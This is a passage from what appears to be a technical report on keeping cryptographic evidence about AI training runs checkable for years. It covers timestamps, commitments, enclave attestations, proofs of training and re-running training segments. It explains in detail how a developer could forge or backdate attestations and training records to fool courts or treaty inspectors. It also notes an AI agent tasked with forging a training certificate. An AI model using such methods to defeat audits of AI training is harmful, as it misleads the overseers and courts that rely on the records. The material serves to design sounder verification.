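SHA-256 might instead fail the way MD5 and SHA-1 did. Researchers learned to make pairs of new files with the same digest, but nobody has published a practical way to match the digest of an existing file. If SHA-256 failed this way in 2034, the developer still couldn't replace a file from 2027. Buldas and Laur (2006) showed that a timestamping scheme can in theory stay secure even if its hash function doesn't prevent collisions. But a developer that secretly knew how to find collisions in 2027 could have prepared two contradictory run records with the same digest, timestamped that digest, and decided in 2037 which record to show.

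### Digests inside the evidence

The archive file has to contain the training program and the run record because the attestation holds only their digests. If the developer timestamped only the attestation, it could replace the program or the run record after the hash was broken. Gondrom and colleagues also require archives to keep the certificates and revocation lists needed to check each timestamp.

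The run record identifies the training data only by digests, so a full renewal includes reading the dataset again. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes as text. One machine that reads a gigabyte per second would need about 17 hours, which is little work for a company that trains large models. But if the developer deleted the data in 2029, it can't do this. After the 2034 break, the publisher could make a fake article whose digest appears in the developer's list.

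With a hash tree, the developer can delete individual files, for example after a privacy request, without weakening the evidence of when the others existed. Encrypted datasets need more care, because if the developer timestamps only the encrypted version, a different key might decrypt it to different data. Gondrom and colleagues therefore advise using only encryption methods that let the owner prove what the original data were.

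Commitments need renewal too. Suppose the developer timestamps its proof and a KZG commitment to the dataset in 2027, and someone uses a quantum computer to recover the setup secret in 2036. The old proof remains good evidence for the claim it was made to prove. But if the court asks a new question about the data, the developer could open the old commitment to a dataset it never used.

The remedy described in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* (Geihs, 2018) is for the developer to use a stronger scheme, before the old one fails, to commit to the dataset and the old commitment together. In 2037 the developer has to open both commitments to the same data. A state that commits to a secret list of its training runs under an AI agreement would have to do the same, and give the other side each new commitment.

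### What the security proofs guarantee

Archives relied on renewal for decades before anyone worked out exactly what it guarantees. Ordinary security proofs cover an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power, which is unrealistic for an archive that has to last 35 years. Geihs models an attacker who is active for as long as the archive exists, and whose computers become faster and may later include quantum computers.

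In this model, an attacker wins by presenting a valid chain for a file and a date if no authority received the file on that date. Geihs proved that this requires forging at least one timestamp while its signature scheme was still in its period of use. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ,

with one term for each authority the verifier accepts. If there are 65,536 authorities and each signature scheme has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of failing during its period of use, the total is 2⁻¹¹².

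The result holds only if each authority signs the correct time, each signature scheme stays secure throughout its period of use, and no authority's key leaks before that period ends. In practice, a dishonest employee is a far greater risk than a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸. If a court accepts 20 authorities and each has a 1% chance of issuing a false date, a forger who can choose among them has up to a 20% chance of finding one that will, so a shorter list would be safer.

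Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping two separate evidence records that use different hash functions and come from timestamping authorities with different signature algorithms. If an algorithm used in one record turns out to have been weak before anyone said so publicly, the other record can still show the date.

For timestamps that rely on published digests instead of signatures, Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions*, found that the proved security falls with the cube of time. Geihs gives the attacker's chance of success as at most

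12 · t³ · (N · R)² · L · δ,

where t is the number of years, N the number of files under each published digest, R the number of digests published per year, L the number of new timestamping schemes per year, and δ the base security level of the hash function. For N = 2³², R = 365, L = 10 and δ = 2⁻¹⁹², the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁴ after one year and 2⁻⁹⁴ after ten. For the medical assistant's 35 years it is about 2⁻⁸⁹.

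These numbers are upper limits on what any attacker could achieve, and no known attack comes close to them. Geihs's proof assumes that the hash function is collision resistant and also that anyone who publishes a digest already knows the file behind it. The second assumption is needed because a forger might not reveal the backdated file until 2037, after the old hash function has failed, while the proof has to show that the forger would have had to do something impossible in 2027.

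Both results concern only whether a file existed on a certain date. A lie that the developer timestamped in 2027 passes every check.

### Could the developer already forge in 2027?

A timestamp from 1 April 2027 protects evidence against anyone who became able to forge it only after that day. The table applies this rule to the breaks described in the earlier sections.

| Break | Earliest date the developer could have forged | Does the 2027 timestamp help? |
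|---|---|---|
| First large quantum computer, built in 2034 | 2034 | Yes |
| Thief copies every participant's part of the setup secret in 2031 | 2031 | Yes |
| Attestation key leaks from a rented server in 2031 | 2031 | Yes |
| Secret mathematical attack on elliptic curves | Unknown, possibly before 2027 | Only if the developer didn't have the attack |
| Developer ran the trusted setup alone and kept the secret | Day of the setup | No |
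| Developer extracted the attestation key from its own server | Day of delivery | No |
| Developer knew of a flaw in its training program | Day it wrote the program | No |

A break by quantum computer is the easiest kind for a court to assess, because no ordinary AI developer could have secretly built a quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve cryptography by 2027. An elliptic-curve attestation or proof reliably dated to 2027 would therefore still be trustworthy after someone built such a computer in 2034.

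If the developer ran the trusted setup alone, a court should give little weight to the developer's proof, even if it was timestamped. A large public ceremony makes it far less plausible that the developer had the setup's secret in 2027.

Enclaves on the developer's own servers are nearly as hard to trust as a private setup, because one engineer could cheaply extract the key before the training run and tell no one.

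The developer may not need a key to forge an attestation. *Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack in which a machine's host software misdirects certain memory writes while AMD's enclave technology starts up. The researchers forged attestations this way without triggering any of the technology's own checks. If the developer had done this in March 2027 and timestamped the result, the timestamp would prove only that the forgery existed by then.

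Flaws can also stay private for months. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists fixes for some processors from 30 January 2026, but AMD didn't publish it until 11 August. Someone who found the flaw independently or by studying the fix could have used it during that time.

It is harder to judge whether someone had an unpublished mathematical attack. Anthropic and OpenAI found unpublished cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and Anthropic notes that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. A company that trains powerful models is therefore likely both to make claims in a training dispute and to have a new attack before most others do. The 2027 developer would have to show that its models couldn't find such attacks in 2027, or that it never used them to look for any.

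### What the timestamp is worth in court

In the copyright case, the judge's odds that the developer trained on the archive are 4q to 1, where q is the chance that a developer with a false claim would have forged the record. If the attestation key has been public since 2031 and the record has no timestamp, q might be 0.9, which makes the odds 3.6 to 1 in the publisher's favour.

To forge evidence with a timestamp from 2027, the developer must have had the key by then and decided to use it. If the judge gives a dishonest developer that owned its servers a 50% chance of having had the key and a 60% chance of using it, q is 0.3. The odds are then 1.2 to 1, so the timestamp barely helps the developer and the publisher still wins narrowly. If the developer instead rented guarded servers from an independent company, and the judge gives it a 1% chance of having had the key and the same 60% chance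 of using it, q is 0.006. The odds are then 1 to 42, and the timestamp wins the case for the developer.

The 60% figure depends on what the developer expected in 2027. Publishers were already suing AI companies by then, so a developer that had copied an archive would have known what to leave out of its run record. In the medical case, a developer would have had to guess ten years in advance that certain drug studies would matter. A timestamp is therefore stronger evidence when the developer had no reason at the time to lie about the data in question.

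Timestamping throughout the run makes a false record harder to prepare. Bayer and colleagues recommend linked digests for records whose exact order matters, such as laboratory notebooks, and suggest that a company link its own records and send only a summary to an outside service. A 90-day run with a digest of the weights every hour would produce 2,160 links. A forger would have to invent a set of weights each hour, before knowing how the real run would end.

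### Keys that can't sign for the past

A signature scheme can also limit which dates a thief can forge. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes one in which the public key stays the same, but the signer replaces the secret key at regular intervals and erases the old one. Each signature includes its period, and a thief who steals the current key can't sign for earlier periods.

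Their scheme relies on squaring numbers modulo a large number whose factors are secret. A small example uses 209, which is 11 × 19, and a new key each year:

| Year | Secret key |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 |
| 2028 | 2² = 4 |
| 2029 | 4² = 16 |
| 2030 | 16² = 256, which is 47 modulo 209 |
| 2031 | 47² = 2,209, which is 119 modulo 209 |

Squaring once more gives 158, which serves as the public key. To sign for 2027, the signer proves knowledge of a number that becomes 158 after five squarings, without revealing it. A thief who steals 119 in 2031 would have to find its square root modulo 209 to get the 2030 key. That is easy with such a small number, but with a number hundreds of digits long it is as hard as finding the factors. (The real scheme uses several secrets and more squarings per period.)

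A quantum computer could find the factors and recover every past key, so this scheme protects against theft but not against that break. Hash-based signatures can also use evolving keys. In one version of XMSS, a scheme standardised in 2018, the signer derives one-time keys from a seed and regularly replaces the seed with its hash. A thief who steals the current seed can't reverse the hash to recover earlier ones, and no known quantum attack makes that practical.

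Forward security fails if the signer keeps an old key. A developer that copied its 2027 key before erasing it could wait until 2037, see what the publisher alleges, and sign a record dated 2027 to fit. With a timestamp, the developer would at least have had to fix the record's contents in 2027. Forward-secure keys therefore make more sense for a timestamping authority, which has no stake in the dispute. Someone who stole the authority's key in 2031 couldn't use it to issue timestamps for 2027.

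### Enclave keys evolve in the other direction

An enclave's key also changes when the owner installs security patches, but this doesn't protect old attestations. Enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* confirms that an AMD chip can still compute its attestation key for every earlier security version. Intel's SGX also lets current software derive keys for older versions, partly so that programs can read data they encrypted before an update.

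| Stolen in 2031 | Can the thief sign as the 2027 machine? | Can the thief sign as a later, patched machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-secure signing key | No | Yes |
| AMD seed for the current firmware | Yes | No |
| Root seed in an AMD chip's fuses | Yes | Yes |

A leak of the root seed, which Shen and Qin extracted from a Milan processor, exposes the keys for past and future versions alike.

A future chip could combine both directions. It would keep one seed a for the firmware version, which the chip can hash only towards older versions, and a second seed b for the year, which it can hash only towards later years. The attestation key for version v and year t would be

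K(v, t) = H(aᵥ, bₜ).

A thief who stole both seeds in 2031 could calculate keys for old firmware, but only the keys for 2031 and later, so they couldn't sign a record for 2027.

The chip would have to keep the yearly seed in erasable memory and could not derive it from the fuses, because fuses are permanent and anyone who read them in 2031 could recompute the seeds from the first year onward. The vendor would also have to certify a key for each year. A developer with physical access could still copy the 2027 seed during 2027, so the evidence would still need an outside timestamp.

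## Can a later break reveal what the evidence was meant to hide?

A timestamp from 2027 can show that a record is older than a break, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the break to read what the record conceals. As *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) explains, a forger has to do the hard calculation before the recipient accepts the message, while an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and wait for a better algorithm. In *ELSA*, Geihs and Buchmann (2018) conclude that an archive can prolong the protection of a file's integrity but not of its confidentiality, so the protection of confidentiality has to be strong enough from the first day.

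The 2027 developer wants to hide its training data and its weights. Some of these secrets lose their value quickly, since few rivals will care in 2037 about the design of a 2027 model. But patient records in the medical assistant's dataset stay sensitive much longer. A patient who was 20 in 2027 may still be alive in 2087, long after any lawsuits about the model have ended.

### Why no commitment can do both forever

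A commitment should be binding, so that the developer can't change the data, and hiding, so that nobody else can read them. Each property can hold against all attackers or only against those with realistic computing power. Cryptographers call the stronger version "statistical", or "perfect" if it has no chance of failure. According to *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009), no commitment scheme can be both statistically binding and statistically hiding.

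No commitment scheme can protect against both a developer and a reader with unlimited computing power. If a developer publishes a single value c, calculated from a message m and a random number r, then c hides m perfectly only if every other message could also produce c with some choice of r. Otherwise, a reader could rule some messages out. But a developer with unlimited computing power could then find a suitable r for any message and open c to it. If only one message fits c, the developer can't open it to a different one, but a reader with unlimited computing power can find the message by trying every m and r until a pair gives c. Damgård and Nielsen (2001) note in *Perfect Hiding and Perfect Binding Universally Composable Commitment Schemes* that this limit applies to any scheme between two parties who exchange ordinary digital messages.

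The Pedersen commitments in zkDL and zkLLMPoT hide perfectly. In the original version, from Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, the secret number is x, the public values are g and h = gˣ, and the commitment is

gᵐ · hʳ = gᵐ⁺ˣʳ,

and the exponent m + xr wraps around at a prime number q.

Suppose q is 11 and x is 7. A developer that commits to the message 3 with r = 4 gets the exponent 3 + 7 × 4 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11. With g = 2 and the powers themselves taken modulo 23, it publishes 2⁹ = 512, which is 6. Each of the 11 possible messages gives the same commitment with exactly one value of r:

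| Message m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number r | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The developer chose r at random, so the commitment gives a reader no reason to prefer any column, even if the reader uses a quantum computer to work out that x is 7. But a developer that learns x can calculate the table too, and can then claim that its message and random number were both 8.

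Pedersen also showed that two different openings of the same commitment reveal x. In the example, x = (3 − 8)/(8 − 4), which is 7 modulo 11. If the developer shows one opening to an auditor in 2029 and a different one to the court in 2037, the court's expert can calculate x and prove that someone has broken the scheme. The 2029 opening is then the credible one, as long as nobody could have found x by 2029.

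### Commitments that fail the other way

An ElGamal commitment, which works like an encryption, has the opposite weakness. The developer also publishes gʳ, which fixes r. In the example, r has to be 4, so even someone who knows x can't open the commitment to any message other than 3. But they can remove the random part and read the message, since 9 − 7 × 4 is 3 modulo 11. Babbush and colleagues write that a quantum attack destroys the binding property of Pedersen commitments and the hiding property of ElGamal commitments.

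A third option is to hash the message together with r. Philippe and colleagues suggest this for treaty declarations. They explain that a state that can find collisions could change its declaration, and a reader who can work backwards from a digest could learn its contents. For an n-bit digest, trying random inputs takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts to find a collision and about 2ⁿ to work backwards, so the commitment usually stops being binding before it stops hiding the message.

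The length of r determines what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. Suppose there are a million plausible datasets, the digest has 256 bits, and the hash function behaves like a random one. If r has 128 bits, there are about 2¹⁴⁸ combinations of dataset and r but 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, so almost certainly only the true dataset matches the digest. If r has 512 bits, every dataset matches the digest for about 2²⁵⁶ values of r, and the reader learns almost nothing.

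Without r, a digest of guessable data hides very little even today. The 2027 run record lists the digest of every data file. If the publisher obtained the record, it could hash its own articles and look for matches. The basic KZG commitment has no random part either, so anyone who guesses the committed polynomial can check the guess.

A short commitment to a large dataset cannot bind a developer with unlimited computing power. A 32-byte commitment has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far fewer than the number of possible datasets, so many datasets must share a value. An ElGamal-type commitment would bind even that developer, but for 60 terabytes of text it would take up at least 60 terabytes. The practical choice for whole datasets is therefore a short commitment whose binding depends on a computationally hard problem, and the developer may as well pick one that also hides perfectly.

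### What an old proof can give away

Proofs of training have the same division. Haitner and colleagues explain that in a classic zero-knowledge protocol built from commitments, the binding property provides soundness and the hiding property keeps the witness secret. Cryptographers call a system a "proof" if it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. An argument can have statistical secrecy, which holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. Proofs with statistical secrecy are possible for some special statements, but researchers don't expect them for every statement that has a checkable witness.

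| | Soundness | Secrecy | After the hard problem is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in the strict sense | Statistical | Usually computational | Old proofs may reveal the dataset |
| Argument with statistical zero knowledge | Computational | Statistical | Anyone who can use the break can forge new ones |

Groth16 belongs in the second row. Its honest proofs look exactly like forgeries made without any dataset, so they can never reveal the dataset. A quantum computer in 2034 would let the developer forge a new Groth16 proof, but it wouldn't help the publisher learn about the dataset from the old one.

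The developer should check that its proof system provides secrecy at all. Babbush and colleagues note that many short proofs don't need the zero-knowledge property, because blockchains use them only to save computation. A proof without that property could contain values from the training run that anyone can read immediately.

Whoever creates the public parameters may also be able to read the committed data. Damgård and Nielsen built a scheme in which some keys make commitments perfectly hiding, while others make them perfectly binding and come with a trapdoor for reading them. Without the trapdoor, nobody can feasibly tell the two kinds of key apart, so a developer that accepted a key from a regulator would have to trust the regulator not to read its data. Pedersen's parameters don't allow this, because the commitments perfectly hide the data even from someone who chose x, as long as x isn't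 zero, which is easy to check.

### Which property should the developer give up?

Haitner and colleagues prefer statistical hiding for most protocols. The parties usually open commitments while the protocol is still running, so binding only has to withstand today's attackers, but the contents of unopened commitments must stay secret afterwards. Designers of electronic voting make the same choice. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) uses perfectly hiding commitments to keep ballots secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power. For one kind of cheating, it assumes an attacker with limited computing power, because the cheating has to succeed before the election ends.

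The 2027 developer may not open its commitment until 2037, so this argument leaves ten years in which binding could fail. A timestamp and timely renewals can close that gap. If the developer uses Pedersen commitments and discrete logarithms become practical to compute in 2034, the timestamp and its renewals can still show which dataset it committed to. With ElGamal commitments, nobody can change the committed dataset, but anyone who has a copy of the commitment and a quantum computer can read the dataset. A court can forbid people to use what they have read, but it can't ensure that every copy is deleted.

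Geihs and Buchmann's system ELSA combines perfect or near-perfect hiding with renewal. One service keeps the commitments and timestamps and learns nothing about the data. Several other organisations hold shares of the data and of the random numbers needed to open the commitments. Reconstructing a file takes a fixed number of shares, and fewer than that reveal nothing, however powerful a thief's computer is. The holders refresh their shares regularly so that a thief can't combine a share stolen in 2028 with one stolen in 2033.

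In a simulated archive of 12,000 files over 100 years, ELSA renewed the timestamps for all the files in 0.34 seconds, while an earlier system took almost 22 minutes. To renew the commitments, the owner also has to retrieve the files and the old random numbers.

*How to Securely Prolong the Computational Bindingness of Pedersen Commitments* (Demirel and Lancrenon, 2015) describes another way to renew a commitment. The developer makes a new, larger Pedersen commitment and proves that it contains the same message as the old one, without revealing anything about the message. This would help if ordinary computers slowly caught up with the old key size, but it wouldn't help for long against a quantum computer, which solves the larger problem almost as easily.

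Perfect hiding also fails if the random numbers leak. The cryptocurrency Litecoin conceals payment amounts with Pedersen commitments, but Babbush and colleagues point out that a quantum attacker can still learn the amounts by breaking the elliptic-curve key exchange from which the sender and receiver derive the random numbers. A developer should therefore generate its random numbers independently and never send them over a connection that someone could later decrypt.

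Quantum communication can partly avoid the trade-off. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) constructs statistically binding commitments whose recipient can issue a certificate that it has deleted the hidden information. Once the recipient has issued a valid certificate, secrecy no longer depends on a computational problem being hard. A recipient of ordinary data cannot prove deletion, because it may have kept a copy. The method would suit an inspector who has finished checking a record, but an archive has to keep its records until the dispute is over, and the cryptography may be broken before then.

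### When an agreement might prefer the reverse

States might sometimes prefer a commitment that nobody can ever change, even if others may eventually read it. Suppose a state commits in 2027 to a list of its large training runs and already knows a secret way to find x. With a Pedersen commitment, it could rewrite the list at any time, and a timestamp from 2027 wouldn't help because the state could already cheat then. An ElGamal-type commitment would still bind the state. Its size isn't a problem for a short list, since 1,000 runs with a kilobyte of description each need only a few megabytes.

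The other side would keep a copy of the list and might be able to read it in 2034. This would be unacceptable for the weapons sites in Philippe and colleagues' proposal. A list of old training runs would probably do less harm, because most of the chips would be obsolete by then. A false entry, however, could still conceal a model that the state was using. If the list also contained the weights or the training methods, the state would have more reason to insist on lasting secrecy.

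Renewal also depends on cooperation. A state that expects to benefit from a failing scheme may refuse to make a new commitment, so an agreement that relies on Pedersen commitments should set the renewal dates in advance. Litecoin's designers also made it possible for the network to switch from Pedersen to ElGamal commitments, which would protect the money supply but weaken privacy.

For hash commitments, Philippe and colleagues suggest that each state propose a hash function it trusts, and that the parties combine the two so that the result is secure if either function is. This lowers the risk that a later break will reveal the committed data or let someone change it undetected, but it doesn't make either protection unconditional.

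### One key for every transaction

Secret Network, a blockchain that processes encrypted transactions inside Intel SGX enclaves, shows how much an enclave break can reveal about the past. Every participating enclave held the same secret, the "consensus seed", and the keys for decrypting users' messages came from that seed. The blockchain was public, so anyone could store the encrypted messages.

In 2022, researchers bought an inexpensive machine with a known processor flaw, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the seed. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that anyone with the seed could have read every private transaction since the chain began. The researchers proved they had the seed by signing a message with a key derived from it, then disposed of their copies of the main network's keys. The flaw didn't let them steal funds or falsify the ledger.

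The flaw had been public since 9 August, and Secret Network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October. Anyone who joined with a vulnerable machine before then could store the sealed seed and extract it years later. The network's developers estimated that 4% of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could also have obtained a sealed copy without registering. Secret Network said it knew of no malicious use before the fix, though SGX.Fail notes that nobody can know for certain. The network later changed its seed, which protected new transactions but not old ones.

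The WireTap researchers reached confidential data by a different route in 2025. According to Secret Network, they used a forged attestation to pass off their own program as a genuine enclave on its test network, and the program was given access. The network had already changed its seed again and suspended the admission of new machines. This attack required the forged attestation to be accepted at the time of the request. An attestation forged later and backdated to 2027 might deceive a court in 2037, but it couldn't have obtained data from a server in 2027.

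The rival network Oasis changes its encryption keys regularly. Oasis claims that past transactions stay protected if someone later breaks into an enclave, because the old keys no longer exist. This is the encryption counterpart of a forward-secure signature, and both fail if someone copied the key while it was in use. For a training run, separate keys for each dataset and each week would similarly limit how much one compromised server could reveal.

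### Attestations, traffic and storage

An attestation doesn't need to contain any secrets. The 2027 developer's report holds measurements, version numbers and the hash of the run record, so the developer can give it to a regulator without worrying that a later break will expose anything. The only precaution the developer should take is to add a long random number to the run record before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses about the record's contents against the hash.

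Data sent to and from the enclave are at much greater risk. Suppose that in 2027 a hospital checked the attestation of the developer's enclave, agreed on an encryption key with it through an elliptic-curve exchange, and sent it patient records. An internet provider or an intelligence agency could have recorded all the traffic between them.

The recording stays unreadable if the attestation key leaks in 2031, because the attestation only showed the hospital whom it was talking to. But if discrete logarithms become practical to compute in 2034, anyone with the recording can calculate the encryption key and read the records. This can happen even when the encryption itself is strong. Zcash encrypts its private payment notes with a method that resists quantum computers, but Babbush and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the recipient's address could recover the key from values on the blockchain.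 They consider this later loss of privacy the most pressing quantum danger for Zcash.

Whether a later break exposes stored data depends on how the enclave protects its disk. If the disk's encryption key is derived from the secret in the chip's fuses, a thief who copied the disk in 2027 can read it after extracting that secret in 2031. The developer can reduce this risk by destroying old disks before anyone copies them.

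A post-quantum key exchange in 2027 would protect the hospital's transfer against known quantum attacks. Combining it with an elliptic-curve exchange is a sensible precaution against an unexpected flaw in the newer method, since nobody can strengthen the encryption of a transfer after it has been recorded. A one-time pad, which adds a secret random bit to every bit of data, would keep the records secret from any future computer. But the pad has to be as long as the data and reach the developer secretly, and a hospital that can deliver it by hand might as well deliver the patient records that way.

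## Can old evidence still be checked, or made afresh?

Evidence can become useless even if nobody breaks its cryptography. If the checking software no longer runs or nobody saved the necessary certificates, an expert in 2037 can't verify even a genuine file with a good timestamp. The developer can easily prevent this in 2027. Replacing evidence that has already failed is much harder, because the developer must have kept the data and weights.

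### The service that Intel closed

SGX attestations originally used a group signature called EPID, which the machine encrypted so that only Intel could read it. Anyone who wanted to verify an attestation had to send it to Intel's server, which returned a signed reply.

Intel closed this service, including every version of its interface, on 2 April 2025. It had already limited access to the test environment in September 2024 and told customers to move to a newer service or to ECDSA attestation. Both alternatives require the program to make a new attestation, which a training run that ended in 2020 can't do.

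If a developer trained a small model in an SGX enclave in 2020 and saved only the raw attestation, outsiders can no longer check it. If the developer also saved Intel's dated reply, an expert can still verify Intel's signature on it.

The 2027 developer is better off because its attestation uses ECDSA. Intel says data-centre customers preferred ECDSA because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel explained on its support forum that the closed service never handled ECDSA attestations, and that whoever relies on one has to verify it themselves. An expert can therefore check the 2027 attestation without Intel's help, but only with files that someone downloaded at the time.

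The download services change too. Intel planned to retire versions 2 and 3 of its certificate service's interface in October 2025, then extended the date to 30 April 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*). It had earlier scheduled version 1 of the closed attestation service's interface to stop working in January 2018, ten months after announcing version 2. Documentation can also disappear, as when Intel removed the references to the closed service from its guide to attestation responses in June 2025.

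### What the archive needs

For the attestation, the developer should save:

- the certificates and revocation lists from 2027
- Intel's signed data from the same month on which patch levels were acceptable
- the program's disk image, source code and build tools
- the verification software and the specification of the attestation format.

The data on patch levels normally expire after about a month. Intel's verification library accepts saved files and lets the user choose the date for the expiry check, so the expert can set it to April 2027. The library will also become outdated, so the developer should keep its source code and a virtual machine that can run it. Intel expects to stop updating the Windows version by the end of 2026, although this doesn't affect the Linux version.

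Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* warns that its table may omit processors past their servicing lifetime, and that Intel may not evaluate whether they need fixes. If researchers discover a flaw in 2036, the expert may therefore have to find out independently whether the 2027 processor had it.

The expert can recalculate the measurement in the attestation from the disk image, but can't tell from the image alone what the program did. To establish that from the source code, the expert has to compile the code and get exactly the same image. Many build tools insert the current time or a folder name into the image, and one different byte changes the measurement. A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer should test that the build is reproducible in 2027, while the original programmers can still fix any problems.

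To keep the proof checkable, the archive needs the verification key, the circuit's source code, the compiler, the verifier program and a written definition of every public input. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reveals only four digests, some budgets and whether the run satisfied a policy. A reader in 2037 would need the policy's text to know what the run had satisfied.

An ambiguous budget can be just as harmful. Suppose the 2027 model has a trillion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trains on one million batches of 15 million tokens each. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁶. If the archive records the number of batches but not whether each holds 15 or 30 million tokens, the same proof also fits a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit.

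A complete archive may reveal trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because the public proof or the verification algorithm essentially encodes it. A developer that wants to keep its procedure secret could deposit the circuit under seal with a custodian and publish only its digest.

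### Running part of the training again

If both the attestation and the proof have failed, the developer can still show that its account of the training run is correct by having the expert repeat parts of the run. This requires checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. Suppose the developer saved one after every 1,000 batches, for 1,000 checkpoints in all. The expert loads a checkpoint, runs the next 1,000 batches in the original order with the original random seeds, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the whole run cost $100 million, repeating one segment costs about $100,000.

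A dishonest developer could invent a training history to fit the finished model. The simplest trick is to present the final weights as the starting weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent this by calculating the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character anywhere in the dataset changes both, so the developer can't easily find a second dataset that leads to the same model. The rule also stops the 2027 developer from starting with weights that an earlier run had trained on the publisher's archive.

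Choi and colleagues also found a way to test checkpoints with little computation. A language model is better at predicting text it has just been trained on than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each segment of training, the verifier compares the model's errors on a sample of the training data with its errors on held-out text. The advantage should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests took 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. In experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters, they detected invented checkpoints and training histories spliced together from two runs.

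The publisher, however, wants to know whether the developer trained on undeclared data. The low-compute test can't detect that, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Repeating a segment of the training can detect it, but only if the expert picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations, because it misses small additions of data.

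Suppose the archive has 10 billion tokens and the developer hid them in ten of the 1,000 segments, adding about 7% to each. If the expert repeats 20 segments chosen at random, for $2 million, the chance of including at least one of the ten is 18%. For a 99% chance, the expert would have to repeat about 370 segments, which would cost $37 million.

### Why two chips give different weights

Repeating a training segment on different chips usually gives slightly different weights. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and each type of chip splits them differently. The differences in the weights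 grow over many training steps.

Researchers have forged training records under earlier protocols that accepted approximate matches. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that makes the auditor's results match the developer's exactly. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between chips. A few results lie so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The developer therefore logs its rounding directions, and the auditor copies them in these cases.

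This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times slower.

If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different model, the auditor and developer can find the first checkpoint where they disagree by comparing hashes. They start in the middle and halve the range each time, so 1,000 checkpoints take about ten comparisons. A court-appointed expert then has to repeat only the segment of training that led to that checkpoint. A developer that refuses to supply a value in time fails the audit.

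The size of the log is the main obstacle for a large run. For the language model, the log took up 18 MB per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 KB per token. At that rate, the 2027 developer's 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500 petabytes, and a trillion-parameter model has many more intermediate results to log. The auditor used only about 20 log entries per step, but Srivastava and colleagues had no reliable way to predict which entries it would use.

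It may be more practical to fix the order of the additions during the original run. Then an expert in 2037 could imitate the old chip in software, even if no working 2027 processor remains. This would be slow, and the expert would need to know exactly how the chip adds and rounds, so the developer should archive that information too.

### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, proposed repeating a random sample of steps during the run itself, which avoids the problem of finding old chips. A recording program on the developer's machine handles each update as follows:

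1. It records the batch and a fingerprint of the weights before the update.
2. The developer runs the update, and the program records a fingerprint of the new weights.
3. The program calculates a random-looking number from these records. In about 1% of cases, the number triggers a check.
4. For a check, the program repeats the update from the original inputs and compares the results.

The program fixes the records before it chooses which updates to check, so the developer can't cheat only on the updates that won't be checked. It signs each record with a new key derived from a hash of the previous key, much like a forward-secure signature. If each bad update has a 1% chance of being caught, there is a 37% chance that 100 bad updates all escape, and a 0.7% chance that 500 do. The proved guarantee is weaker against small changes designed to leave the fingerprint intact, although such attacks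 failed in the experiments.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

For the publisher, the most useful part is a rolling hash, which the program calculates for every stretch of text of a chosen length. The publisher can hash its own articles and search the certificate for matches. If the developer moved one comma in an article, most of its rolling hashes would still match. (Anyone else with the certificate can test guesses about the training data in the same way.)

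In 2037, the expert would need the certificate, the starting weights and optimizer state, the final weights, and a list of genuine versions of the recording program. The certificate alone wouldn't let the expert repeat the 2027 checks, because it holds only small samples of the results. Its value depends on whether the developer could have tampered with the recording program.

The practical version hides its secret keys in deliberately obscure code, on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't extract the keys or alter the code. They gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed, but a developer preparing for a lawsuit would have years. They don't claim that the code is exhaustively secure. Their paper cites a well-known 2002 design for hiding keys in software, which cryptographers broke in 2004.

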